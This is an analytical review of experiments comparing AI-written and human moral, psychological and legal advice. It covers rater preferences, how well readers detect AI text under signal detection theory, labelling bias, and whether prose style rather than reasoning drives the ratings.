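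The unlabelled group also provides a second measurement of lay opinion. It had 212 people, about twice as many as the pilot's whole lay sample, and its preference for GPT-4 was 53.7%, compared with 59.6% in the pilot. That is close to the experts' 55.5% and the MBA students' 51.3%. Perhaps the three groups never differed, and the pilot's lay readers happened to favour GPT-4 unusually strongly.

Four of the dilemmas went against the general pattern: readers were less likely to choose the AI after seeing its advice than before. These dilemmas were about the unattended beach gear, a reward for a stolen bicycle, the admission fee at a site linked to the Confederacy, and a department chair who wanted to use ChatGPT for paperwork. Meincke and colleagues noticed that in these cases Appiah had said clearly what to do, whereas GPT-4 had been more abstract. The dilemmas were also less emotional than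 most of the others. This observation was made after the fact and is based on only four cases, but it suggests that lay readers do respond to what the advice says, at least when one answer settles the question and the other avoids it.

### Had the models already read the column?

A model trained on Appiah's published answers could repeat them instead of generating its own advice. To prevent this, the Wharton team used a version of GPT-4 trained on information up to September 2021 and unchanged since March 2023. All 20 dilemmas appeared in or after May 2023, so the model can't have memorised Appiah's answers.

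Dillion's experiment is less secure because, as Meincke and colleagues note, some of her dilemmas may date from before the end of GPT-4o's training data. However, memorised answers would make the two sets of advice more alike, which would explain a tie better than it explains a preference for the model's advice. If GPT-4o had memorised some of Appiah's replies, it must have added something that readers liked, even if only warmer wording.

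GPT-4 had very probably been trained on many of Appiah's earlier columns, as Terwiesch and Meincke accept. Terwiesch told Scientific American that the model had learned "to pretend to be Dr. Appiah" from his work. This hardly matters to someone who just wants useful advice, but it does matter if its tie with Appiah is supposed to show that GPT-4 can reason about ethics as well as a philosopher can. A model may be able to apply an expert's usual considerations to a new case without being able to arrive at them itself. Much the same problem arose with DigiDan.

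### Is a newspaper columnist the right opponent?

Appiah writes for a general audience, in about 340 words, and can't ask his correspondents questions, which is how good moral advice in person often starts. Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that they compared GPT-4 with his newspaper writing, not with his ability to advise people. Their experiment also includes only one columnist, so readers who dislike his manner would favour the model for reasons unrelated to ethics. Howe and colleagues got a similar result with ten columns, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

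Kilov and colleagues' experiment with scenarios full of irrelevant detail provides the most relevant evidence on whether lay readers can tell an expert's moral reasoning from anyone else's. They had 12 professional philosophers with expertise in moral philosophy answer the same scenarios as the models and untrained people, and kept the best of the philosophers' three answers to each. Then 586 lay readers compared the answers in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them. They did not rate the philosophers significantly above the untrained people on any of the five questions.

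Kilov and colleagues had predicted that the philosophers would win. They take the result to suggest that the untrained people reasoned about these cases as well as the philosophers did. That may be right, since the scenarios were about everyday dealings between people, where a philosophy degree might not help much. But perhaps the philosophers did reason better and the lay readers couldn't tell.

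Either explanation makes a victory over Appiah in front of lay readers less impressive. If philosophers are no better than other people at everyday dilemmas, he isn't a much higher standard than a thoughtful layperson. If they are better but lay readers don't notice, then lay readers' ratings can't show that a model has matched him. Kilov and colleagues used only lay judges, but expert judges could help decide between the two explanations by rating the philosophers' and untrained people's answers blind.

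*Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, an article in Scientific American, gives another reason to doubt that experts give better advice. It describes experiments with a word-search game in which players advised by top scorers did no better than those advised by low scorers. A fine moral philosopher might likewise be a mediocre adviser because he doesn't know how he does what he does. The clergy on the Wharton panel advise people as part of their work, but there were only five of them.

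### Useful advice and sound advice

The experts judged which advice was more useful, but advice can be useful without being well reasoned, for example because it is kind, easy to follow, or what the person needed to hear. Terwiesch and Meincke concede that they treated usefulness as a single quality, although it has several parts, such as practicality and compassion. They defend the question by arguing that most dilemmas have no single correct answer, so the best test of advice is whether it helps the person who asked.

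Usefulness is a reasonable standard for a newspaper column, but asking experts to rate it is a poor way to find out whether they think a model reasons well. Dillion's lay readers were asked about moral correctness, which is closer to that question, and they favoured GPT-4o. So lay readers have judged both usefulness and correctness, while experts have judged only usefulness. Nobody seems to have asked a panel of ethicists which of two anonymous replies, Appiah's or a model's, has the better argument.

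Averaging ratings also puts advice that divides readers at a disadvantage. Suppose one adviser gives sensible advice that every reader scores at 5. Another gives advice that changes how half the readers see the problem, who score it at 7, and annoys the rest, who score it at 1. The second adviser averages 4 and ranks lower, even though half the readers found that advice much more valuable. Terwiesch and Meincke raise this point themselves, and add that developers train models like GPT-4 on human feedback, which probably discourages controversial answers.

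Appiah's explanation is similar. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that Appiah, in emails after the study, attributed the result to the model's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". An average view is unlikely to offend many readers, and it may also be correct, since widely shared moral views are often right. But readers who rate it highly because it is familiar aren't assessing the argument.

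### Did the judges have time to think?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, objects to using crowds of online readers as judges. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he says that someone who reads a question quickly may struggle to accept an answer that Appiah reached after long and earnest thought. Marcus thinks it "wrongheaded" to suppose that casual readers' average verdict is more reliable than Appiah's.

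The experts weren't casual readers, and they didn't prefer Appiah either, but they worked fairly quickly. Those who compared two answers took a median of 39 minutes over ten dilemmas and a short survey, or less than four minutes per dilemma. For each dilemma, they had to read a letter of perhaps 150 words and two replies totalling about 670. At a typical 240 words a minute, the reading takes nearly three and a half minutes, which left about half a minute for deciding. The lay readers took 29 minutes, so they would have had to read faster than that even if they never stopped to think.

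Marcus's objection therefore applies to the experts too, if less strongly. In half a minute, a judge can notice that one reply is kinder or clearer, but probably can't check whether a reply has overlooked something in the letter, such as the trust-fund owner's invented job. The judges read the advice much as people casually read a column, which is appropriate for studying columns but not for testing reasoning.

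Judges also can't tell from a single reply whether a model's advice is consistent. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports a 2023 experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for or against depending on the wording of the question, each time with well-phrased but rather shallow arguments. Human advisers change their minds too, but one whose conclusions reversed with the wording of a question would soon lose their reputation for wisdom. A judge who sees only one of ChatGPT's answers may find it sensible, and the Wharton team and Kilov's both showed judges one answer per model for each case.

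### Experts and newer models

The Wharton panel judged a model from March 2023. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which ethicists blindly rate moral advice from a 2025 or 2026 model. For the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Putting AI to the Test*, a physician, an ethicist and a medical student examined five chatbots' responses to three medical dilemmas, but they knew the responses came from chatbots. Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares recent models with philosophers, but an automated judge does the scoring.

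The nearest blind expert ratings come from other fields. Meng's panel of philosophy scholars and students scored GPT-4.5's answers above professors'. Law professors usually preferred AI answers to their peers', according to Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists judged psychological advice without knowing its source. They preferred the AI's advice overall and rated it higher on two kinds of empathy, but their ratings of scientific quality did not differ significantly.

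The clinicians' result is the most suggestive for ethics, because they scored scientific quality separately from empathy and the AI was clearly ahead only on empathy. If ethicists scored the argument and the empathy of moral advice separately, they might well prefer to send a troubled reader a model's reply without thinking its argument any better than Appiah's. Testing this with a panel of 100 would cost $25,000 at the $250 that the Wharton team paid each expert.

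## How well do readers detect AI moral reasoning, and does suspecting it change their verdict?

In a study by Meincke and colleagues, lay readers who were told which ethical advice came from an AI chose it about seven percentage points less often than readers who didn't know. Outside an experiment, readers seldom get such a label and have to guess. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people to guess who had written each of a series of moral justifications and to say whether they agreed with it. The readers guessed better than chance but made many mistakes. They agreed less with the justifications they took to be a machine's, but it is much harder to tell whether the suspicion caused the disagreement.

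### Sixty scenarios and two models from 2022

The researchers took 60 scenarios from earlier work in moral psychology. Some have no moral stakes, such as whether to buy a computer now or wait for a promotion. In the "impersonal" dilemmas, the harm happens at a distance, such as when you divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In the "personal" dilemmas, you do the harm yourself, such as by pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. People tend to find the personal dilemmas harder and are less willing to sacrifice anyone in them.

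Thirty people answered yes or no to the scenarios and gave their reasons. The researchers also put each scenario 30 times to each of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Both are GPT-3.5 models from 2022, so they were already old when readers judged their answers in spring 2024. Garcia and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of that generation.

One group of 77 readers judged davinci-002's answers mixed with human answers, and another group of 76 did the same with davinci-003's. Each reader saw about 46 answers, one at a time, about half of them from the model. For each answer, readers said whether a human or an AI had written it, whether they agreed with the yes-or-no verdict, and whether they agreed with the justification. They earned a 5-cent bonus each time they correctly identified the source.

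Readers in Garcia's study knew from the start that a machine had written some of the answers, whereas Aharoni and colleagues collected ratings before mentioning computers. Garcia's agreement scores are therefore not fully blind, because readers were guessing each answer's source while deciding whether they agreed with it.

The readers identified the source correctly 64% of the time with davinci-002 and 71% of the time with davinci-003. The published test statistics imply a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for each average, so the gap is about 3.5 times its own standard error, too large to attribute to chance. The newer model was easier to spot, apparently because it was more pedantic and spelled out things few people would bother to write. One scenario asks whether to leave a man in need by the roadside to protect your car's leather upholstery. Davinci-003 restated the question,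 explained that human life matters more than possessions, and called the ruined seats "a small price to pay for saving someone's life".

Readers tended to call an answer human if it was short, contained a typing error or used the first person. These were real clues, because the models wrote longer answers, rarely mistyped and used the first person less. To remove some of these clues, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's justifications, telling it to keep the ideas, use simple language, stay under 120 characters, make an occasional spelling mistake such as "teh", and imitate the phrasing of three real human answers. GPT-3.5 made too many typos, so the researchers corrected some.

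A third group of 77 readers judged these "humanised" answers. Accuracy fell below 60% but was still reliably above chance. These readers still treated typos as a sign of a human writer, though typos were now equally common in the human and AI answers. Use of the first person remained a useful clue because the rewriting instructions hadn't mentioned it.

### Putting the tests on one scale

Garcia's readers saw one answer at a time, Aharoni's saw two, and those in the Dennett experiment saw five. Sensitivity (d′) allows a rough comparison across the three experiments.

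Here d′ is how much more machine-like a reader finds the machine texts than the human texts, on average, measured in standard deviations. The calculation sets the average for human texts at 0 and for machine texts at d′, and assumes that impressions vary equally for both.

A reader who sees one text should say "machine" if her impression is above d′/2, the halfway point. A reader who sees two should pick the more machine-like one. The difference between her two impressions averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, since both impressions vary. If *P* is the proportion of correct answers, and *z*(*P*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean of a bell curve below which a proportion *P* of it lies, then

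- with one text, d′ = 2 × *z*(*P*);
- with two texts, d′ = √2 × *z*(*P*).

For Garcia's two groups, *z*(0.64) is 0.358 and *z*(0.71) is 0.553. Doubling these values gives a d′ of 0.72 for davinci-002 and 1.11 for davinci-003. For Aharoni's readers, d′ is √2 × 0.553, or 0.78.

With five texts, a reader looking for the human text is right if it seems more human than all four others. R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*, a help page for statistical software, sets out the general rule, which for five texts is

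*P* = ∫ φ(*x* − d′) Φ(*x*)⁴ d*x*.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. No simple formula gives d′ from *P*, but a computer can search for the value that fits. A d′ of 1.05 gives a *P* of 51%, which is what the Dennett experts scored.

The last column of the table gives the score we would expect from the same d′ in a choice between two texts.

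| Readers and machine texts | Texts seen at once | Correct | d′ | Expected with two texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett, fine-tuned GPT-3 | 5 | 51% | 1.05 | 77% |
| Lay readers, same model | 5 | 24% | 0.16 | 55% |
| Aharoni's readers, GPT-4 | 2 | 71% | 0.78 | 71% |
| Garcia's readers, davinci-002 | 1 | 64% | 0.72 | 69% |
| Garcia's readers, davinci-003 | 1 | 71% | 1.11 | 78% |
| Garcia's readers, humanised davinci-002 | 1 | under 60% | under 0.51 | under 64% |

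Measured by sensitivity, the experts' result is among the best, although their 51% looks worse than every score except the lay readers' in the same experiment. Aharoni's readers and Garcia's davinci-003 group both scored 71%, but Garcia's group did better because they judged each text on its own, which is harder than judging it beside another. Given a choice between two texts, most of these groups would be right about 70% to 80% of the time. That is far better than guessing, but a teacher or editor who was wrong about one text in four couldn't rely on her own judgement to accuse anyone.

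The conversion depends on assumptions that real readers may not meet. One is that readers have no bias towards either answer. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, accuracy reflects both how well someone can tell two things apart and how cautiously she responds. Imagine a reader who says "AI" only when she is nearly sure. She catches 40% of the machine texts and wrongly accuses 12% of the human ones, so her accuracy is (40% + 88%)/2 = 64%, the same as the davinci-002 group's. The general formula for single texts, which the University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory* gives in its teaching notes, subtracts *z* for the false alarms from *z* for the hits:

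d′ = *z*(0.40) − *z*(0.12) = −0.25 + 1.17 = 0.92.

Her sensitivity is therefore higher than the 0.72 that her accuracy suggests. If Garcia's readers were cautious in this way, the table underestimates them.

The 77% could also be quite inaccurate because the five-text conversion assumes that all four machine answers are equally hard to tell from Dennett's. An expert who always ruled out three of them and guessed between the fourth and Dennett's would also score about 50% on the five texts. If she saw Dennett's answer beside one of the four chosen at random, she would be right 87.5% of the time (always for the three bad imitations and half the time for the good one).

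The experts made only 250 choices, so sampling error leaves a range of about 0.85 to 1.25 for their d′, and we can't say whether they did better or worse than the davinci-003 group. Averaging Aharoni's results pair by pair makes little difference, giving 0.81 instead of 0.78.

Even if the conversions were perfect, comparing readers or models across these experiments wouldn't be fair. The experts knew Dennett's opinions, Aharoni's readers had studied every pair before guessing, and Garcia's readers had dozens of answers to practise on. The human writers ranged from a famous philosopher to anonymous survey participants. Each d′ measures how well particular readers told particular texts apart, so the table can't show whether machine writing became easier or harder to detect between 2022 and 2024.

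### Are newer models harder to spot?

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison, though not on moral reasoning. It uses explanations of why characters in short stories behave as they do, for example when someone is lying or being ironic. The researchers kept only correct explanations, so nobody could identify a writer by a mistake about the story. Each of 3,824 people saw one human explanation beside one by GPT-4 or GPT-5 and made a single choice. Half had to find the AI's explanation and the other half the human's. The researchers also gave the same tasks to GPT-4 and GPT-5.

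The table gives each group's d′, with the corresponding accuracy in brackets. Zhao and colleagues published larger d′ values because they left out the division by √2 that the scale above requires for two texts.

| Judges and AI answers | Asked to find the AI | Asked to find the human |
|---|---|---|
| People judging GPT-4 | 0.96 (75%) | 0.78 (71%) |
| People judging GPT-5 | 0.54 (65%) | 0.19 (55%) |
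| GPT-4 judging GPT-4 | 0.56 (65%) | −0.78 (29%) |
| GPT-5 judging GPT-5 | 1.48 (85%) | 1.42 (84%) |

These figures are approximate because Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair of texts, from only eight judgements per task. Their correction for such small numbers caps d′ at about 1.8 on this scale, so the GPT-5 judge is probably even better than its score indicates.

People found GPT-5 much harder to detect than GPT-4, but a simple statistical model could still separate its answers from human ones 92.5% of the time, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4's. The model used 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typos. People tended to treat long answers as AI-written, which had worked with GPT-4 but didn't work with GPT-5, because its answers weren't noticeably longer than people's. GPT-5's dense punctuation and lack of typos would have been better clues, and people who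 used chatbots at least a few times a week made better use of them when looking for the AI.

Readers may fail to tell AI-written texts from human ones because the texts are alike or because the readers are looking for the wrong clues. Low scores from human judges don't show which explanation is right, but if another judge can tell the same texts apart, the texts aren't identical.

The difference between the two columns is also a problem for the common scale. With two texts, identifying the AI's answer also identifies the human's, yet people judging GPT-5 did clearly better when asked to find the AI's. GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer whichever it was asked to find, so it scored well below chance in one task. Aharoni's readers had to find the computer's text and those in the Dennett experiment had to find the human's, so the wording of the question may explain some of the gap between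 Aharoni's readers and the Dennett experiment's lay readers.

How often judges mistake a model for a person also depends on the instructions the model receives. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges questioned a person and a machine. GPT-4.5 passed when told to adopt a humanlike persona, and judges took it for the human more often than they took the real person. The same systems did not reliably pass without that instruction. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports, from 2,318 judgements, that readers could not distinguish news texts by six families of models from human writing.

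None of this newer work tested moral reasoning. But judging by the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-5, readers would probably do worse than 71% if someone repeated Aharoni's experiment with a current model, especially one told to write like a student.

### Which answers did readers agree with?

Garcia's readers agreed more with people than with the models on the non-moral questions and showed no clear preference on the impersonal dilemmas. They agreed more with the models on the personal dilemmas, but the difference was statistically reliable only for davinci-003.

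Garcia and colleagues suggest that readers may value deliberate reasoning when a dilemma is painful, and that the models' answers seem more deliberate. The verdicts themselves may also explain the agreement. Half of the agreement score comes from the yes-or-no verdict, and davinci-003 rejected the sacrifices in the personal dilemmas more consistently than people did. A writer who nearly always gives the majority's verdict will get more agreement than a typical member of the public, regardless of the quality of the reasons.

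An invented example shows how large this advantage could be. Suppose that 70% of people think it is wrong to push someone off the bridge. A randomly chosen reader and a randomly chosen human writer will give the same verdict in

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of cases. If a model says "wrong" 95% of the time, the reader will share its verdict in

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68%

of cases. The model gains ten percentage points without giving a single better argument. This would also explain why the preference was weaker for davinci-002, which was more willing to accept the sacrifices. Separate results for verdicts and justifications, or a comparison limited to answers with the same verdict, would show how much of the preference is left for the reasoning to explain.

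On the personal dilemmas, readers agreed with the humanised answers about as often as with people's answers, so the preference for the model's answers disappeared. This is some evidence that the wording of the justifications mattered. Garcia and colleagues conclude that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable a moral judgement seems.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this. The rewritten answers came from davinci-002, and readers had not reliably preferred it even before the rewriting. Cutting a justification to 120 characters can remove reasons as well as polish. In the original answers, neither length nor typos predicted whether readers agreed.

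The result also depends on how the researchers divided the data. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reported that humanising left the difference in agreement unchanged. The change appears in the 2026 article, which analyses each kind of scenario separately. Separating them is sensible because the preference existed only on the personal dilemmas, but the researchers had not preregistered the analysis, so the finding needs replicating.

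### Does suspicion cause disagreement?

Garcia and colleagues also sorted the answers by who each reader believed had written them. With both groups combined, readers agreed less with answers they had called AI-written than with answers they had called human, on every kind of scenario. The researchers call this an anti-AI bias and find it paradoxical because readers favoured the models' answers on the hardest dilemmas but attributed the answers they liked to people.

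On the personal dilemmas, however, no single group clearly showed both effects behind the paradox. Only the davinci-003 group reliably preferred the model's answers, and only the davinci-002 group reliably disagreed with answers they believed to be AI-written.

That doesn't mean the davinci-003 group ignored their suspicions. Suppose they agreed with the model's answers ten percentage points more often than with people's, and their guesses about the source made no difference. About 71% of the answers they called AI-written really were, compared with 29% of those they called human. The answers they called AI-written should therefore have won more agreement, by

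10 × (0.71 − 0.29) = 4.2 points.

Instead, these answers did very slightly worse. Something may have offset the advantage, though the group is too small to measure such a modest effect well.

The harder problem is establishing causation, because nobody assigned these beliefs to the readers, who formed them while reading the text they were judging. Suspicion may have lowered their agreement, but the disagreement may also have come first. For example, a reader appalled by an argument for pushing someone off a bridge may conclude that only a machine would write it. Garcia and colleagues similarly suggest that people may attribute judgements they like to humans, to avoid the discomfort of siding with an AI.

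Some features of a text may also make readers both disagree with it and suspect that an AI wrote it. The researchers trained a program to predict readers' responses from the words in each answer. Words about costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", predicted disagreement, and in the humanised answers such words also predicted that readers would suspect an AI. The models were no more likely than people to favour sacrificing one person for several, so readers seem to have relied partly on a stereotype of AI as calculating.

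To isolate the effect of suspicion, researchers have to show people identical texts and assign the labels at random. In one study in *Me vs. the machine?*, everyone read advice by ChatGPT, but half were told that another online worker had written it. Readers who knew ChatGPT had written it rated it less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and were less inclined to recommend following it.

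Other experiments have found that labels have less effect. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), readers preferred AI relationship advice to human advice even when the labels were wrong. However, 31% of participants in one experiment failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may not have taken in the label. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or with no author named. The label made no systematic difference to average ratings.

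A label can affect individual readers even if the average response doesn't change. Todasco and Cesare found that people with a more favourable attitude to AI were more willing to recommend stories labelled as AI-written, but not those labelled as human-written. The reactions of readers who like AI and those who dislike it may partly cancel out in the average.

These experiments suggest that believing a machine wrote a text can lower people's opinion of it, but the effect is often modest and sometimes absent. Garcia's evidence is compatible with such an effect but can't establish its size. The researchers attribute the link between belief and agreement to people favouring their own group, so they expect it to persist with newer models, though they say this too needs testing.

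### Opinions about AI and ratings of its logic

People's general opinion of AI might also affect how they judge an argument. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave students at a Chinese university two passages on whether family education leaves Chinese children lacking critical thinking. Both came from drafts of the same student's paper. He produced the first draft with Baidu's chatbot Wenxin Yiyan and wrote the second himself.

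The researchers chose the passages because each had different strengths and weaknesses. The AI's passage was clearly organised but gave few reasons and examples, and it cited studies that don't exist. The student's was vivid and easy to read, but opinionated and weak in its logic. In the first part of the research, 129 students rated the logical argumentation of both passages from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. They then said which one they thought was the AI's, and at least 90% were right.

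On average, readers preferred the student's passage, but about a quarter preferred the AI's. Those who preferred the AI's passage tended to take the invented studies for real evidence, while those who preferred the student's often mistook its smoothness for logic and overlooked its digressions.

In the second part, another group of students rated the same passages and answered 23 questions about AI writing in general. Their opinion of AI's logic predicted the difference between their two ratings better than their opinion of its style or creativity did. Cun and colleagues conclude that preconceptions about AI shaped how readers judged the logic.

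This result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers never varied what readers believed about who wrote the passages, so they didn't test whether believing a text to be AI-written lowers its rating. Readers also seem to have given their opinions of AI after rating the passages, when most had probably guessed which was which. Admiring the AI's passage might well have led them to report a higher opinion of AI's logic, rather than the other way round.

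Even the direction of the link between readers' opinion of AI's logic and their ratings of its arguments is unclear. Cun and colleagues write that people who think well of AI's logic overrate its arguments, but in their printed averages, readers who scored the AI's passage higher had the lower opinion of AI's logic (3.46 against 3.76). The column headings may have been swapped. The study also used only one pair of passages, so any effect could be peculiar to those two texts.

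The researchers also tried to teach 80 of the students what to look for, with a 30-minute lecture on logical argumentation before the first part. The other 49 had no lecture. Students who heard the lecture rated the human passage lower on average (3.78, compared with 4.20) and commented more often on the arguments themselves. The AI passage scored about the same in both groups, 3.46 and 3.56. But the students who heard the lecture were undergraduates in writing classes and the others were master's students on a different course, so the lecture may not have caused the difference.

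## Are readers rewarding good reasoning or good prose?

In a study by Cun and colleagues, some of the Chinese students who compared two passages mistook smooth writing for logic. If readers generally do this, a language model could win a blind rating without reasoning better than its human competitor. Psychologists have good evidence that people make a similar mistake with single statements. There is much less evidence that this explains the ratings of AI-written reasoning, and a large blind comparison by law professors is partly evidence against it.

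### Why easy reading can feel like truth

In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short factual statements, some true and some false, and asked which were true. Some statements were easy to read against the white background, while others were in a colour such as yellow that made them hard to read. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, people called the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones true more often than that, whether or not they were.

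Psychologists call this feeling of mental ease processing fluency. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* gives the usual explanation: people have learned from experience that ease tends to go with truth, so they use it as a clue when they can't observe the truth directly. Statements seem truer when they are repeated or spoken in a way that is easy to understand. Ease is also pleasant, and *Make It Short and Easy* cites experiments in which it made people like things more.

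Rhyme is closer to prose style than print colour is. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* lists an experiment in which people judged rhyming aphorisms to be more accurate than unrhymed ones. Rhyming changes a saying's wording but leaves its message much the same.

If the same thing happens in blind ratings, readers should give higher marks to the easier of two equally sound texts. They should also rate it higher on qualities that have little to do with ease, such as the author's virtue, because the pleasant feeling of easy reading can influence their answer to any question. The effect should be smaller than it is with trivia, though, because the reader of an argument can check whether the conclusion follows, while someone who has no idea whether a trivia statement is true has little else to go on.

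The ratings in the first moral Turing test only partly fit the idea that easy reading raises ratings in general. Aharoni's readers put GPT-4 ahead on virtue and trustworthiness as well as intelligence, but not on compassion, which a general effect should also have raised.

### Polished prose can be hard to read

Polished prose isn't always easy to read. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* compared political messages written by language models with messages written by people. Words of more than seven letters made up 25.6% of the models' text and 21.5% of the people's, and the models' messages required a slightly higher school reading level. If only ease of reading mattered, the models' messages should have been at a disadvantage.

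So a preference for AI prose may need a different explanation from the one Reber and Schwarz tested. Readers may take long words and formal sentences as a sign that the writer is educated, and so probably right. They would still be responding to style, but this explanation predicts that harder prose will sometimes do better.

Length may have a similar effect. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students compared a short and a verbose version of an acknowledgement of debt. They generally preferred the verbose one, and the researchers suggest that legal professionals associate length with precision.

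### The reply to the first moral Turing test

In November 2025 *Scientific Reports*, which had published Aharoni's experiment, published a reply called *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, summarise the reply as saying that specialised language and "advanced psycholinguistic features" can predispose people to see a machine as morally superior. Psycholinguistic features are measurable properties of words, such as how common or how concrete they are.

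GPT-4 clearly used more specialised language in places, such as its answer about the gunpoint robbery. But the title of the reply makes the stronger claim that style *drives* the ratings, which Aharoni's data can't establish however carefully anyone measures the wording.

GPT-4's texts may differ from the students' in both style and reasoning, so either could explain the preference. To show that style causes it, a researcher would have to reword an argument without changing its reasons and find that the ratings changed. The original experiment didn't include this comparison, so its data can only show that style and high ratings are correlated.

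Aharoni and the philosopher Eddy Nahmias published an answer alongside the reply. Liew and colleagues cite that answer and the original article for the idea that sophisticated language and structure may shape how intelligent a model seems. If that is a fair summary, the two sides agree that style probably matters, but they could still disagree about how much of the preference it explains and whether readers are mistaken to respond to it.

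### Sixteen law professors

The best evidence on the other side comes from contract law. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 American professors who teach the subject from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor then answered ten questions written by other people. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM draws its answers from documents the user supplies, in this case the casebook.

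Some of the questions only ask what happened in a famous case. Others require the student to apply a rule to new facts. In one of these, A offers B an autographed poster for $20, but says that B can accept only by having the words "Contracts Are Cool" written in the sky over their city. B sends a telegram accepting the offer, and the student must decide whether they have a contract.

In 2,918 comparisons, the professors read two unlabelled answers, neither of them their own, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They chose the AI's answer over a professor's about 75% of the time, and each of the 16 professors did so at least 56% of the time. The most successful professor's answers beat the AI's in about half of their comparisons, and the least successful professor's did so in 3%.

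To find out how much of this was due to style, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer from its words and sentence structure. For each pair, they took the difference between the two answers on each feature. They then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that here predicts which answer a professor will choose from those seven differences. If two answers differ by one standard deviation on a feature with coefficient *β*, and are the same on the other six, the one with more of that feature should win with probability

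*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*)).

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Length (logarithm) | 0.634 | 65% |
| Confident tone | 0.060 | 51% |
| Reasoning nuance | 0.018 | 50% |
| Structural organisation | −0.006 | 50% |
| Legal anchors | −0.058 | 49% |
| Clarity | −0.262 | 43% |
| Pedagogical support | −0.371 | 41% |

Only length, clarity and pedagogical support have effects clearly different from zero. Longer answers did better. Answers with more pedagogical support, measured by questions to the student and step-by-step guidance, did worse. "Clearer" answers also did worse, though clarity here means the Flesch reading-ease score, which rises as words and sentences get shorter. The professors tended to prefer harder-to-read text, the opposite of what one would expect from processing fluency.

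The researchers then used the seven features to predict how often the AI would win. It won more often than predicted, and the difference was largest in the tenth of comparisons where its predicted chance of winning was lowest.

A rough calculation also suggests that length alone can't explain the AI's 75.3% win rate, which corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.753/0.247) ≈ 1.12. For length to account for all of it, the AI's answers would have had to be about 1.12/0.634 ≈ 1.8 standard deviations longer than the professors'. That seems unlikely, because the researchers told the models to aim for 50 to 108 words, the range covering the middle half of the professors' sample answers.

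### What the seven features leave out

Salinas and colleagues conclude that the rest of the AI's advantage is plausibly due to the substance of its answers. They may well be right, but the rest reflects everything that the seven features don't measure, including a good deal of style.

The Flesch score shows how much such a measure can miss. Its formula is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

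Reversing the order of an answer's sentences leaves its score unchanged, although the answer may no longer make sense. The score also barely moves if a misplaced "not" makes the answer legally wrong. The researchers say that none of their seven features accounts for meaning. A feature called "reasoning nuance" therefore can't distinguish a careful qualification from an empty one. The features also have no obvious way to measure whether each sentence leads naturally to the next, which is much of what people mean by good prose.

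The control can also remove too much. In another of the 40 questions, somebody promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz and shouts "I REVOKE!" when the swimmers are halfway there. Can the winner still insist on the prize? Here are three invented answers:

- "Yes. You can't revoke once they've started swimming."
- "Yes. The swimmers could accept only by finishing the race, so it would be unfair to let you back out once they'd begun relying on your promise."
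- "Yes. This is a classic question about revocation, which students often find tricky, and it shows how important timing is in the law of contract."

The second and third answers are about equally long, so a measure of length treats them alike, but only the second gives a reason. When the second answer beats the first, the model attributes the win to length, even though the extra words are the reasoning. Controlling for length therefore removes some good reasoning along with the padding, so the true share due to content could be larger or smaller than the calculation suggests.

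The professors could also flag any answer as likely to harm a student's learning, and on average they flagged 12.1% of their colleagues' answers but only 3.5% of the AI's. This is probably the best sign that content mattered, since professors are unlikely to call an answer harmful just because it is clumsily written. Some of the flagged answers may have been too brief to be useful. The researchers had asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid looking anything up.

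But little in the results suggests that the professors were responding to reasoning in particular. Gemini won 74% of its comparisons on the hypothetical cases, which require the most reasoning, and 77% on questions about what a case or statute says. If better reasoning were its main strength, we would expect it to do better on the hypothetical cases. Accuracy, completeness and a pleasant manner would all help with both kinds of question. The professors who wrote the questions thought that 24 of the 40 had a clear answer, so someone could mark the answers to those as right or wrong. If the AI still won when both answers were right, correctness alone couldn't explain the professors' preference.

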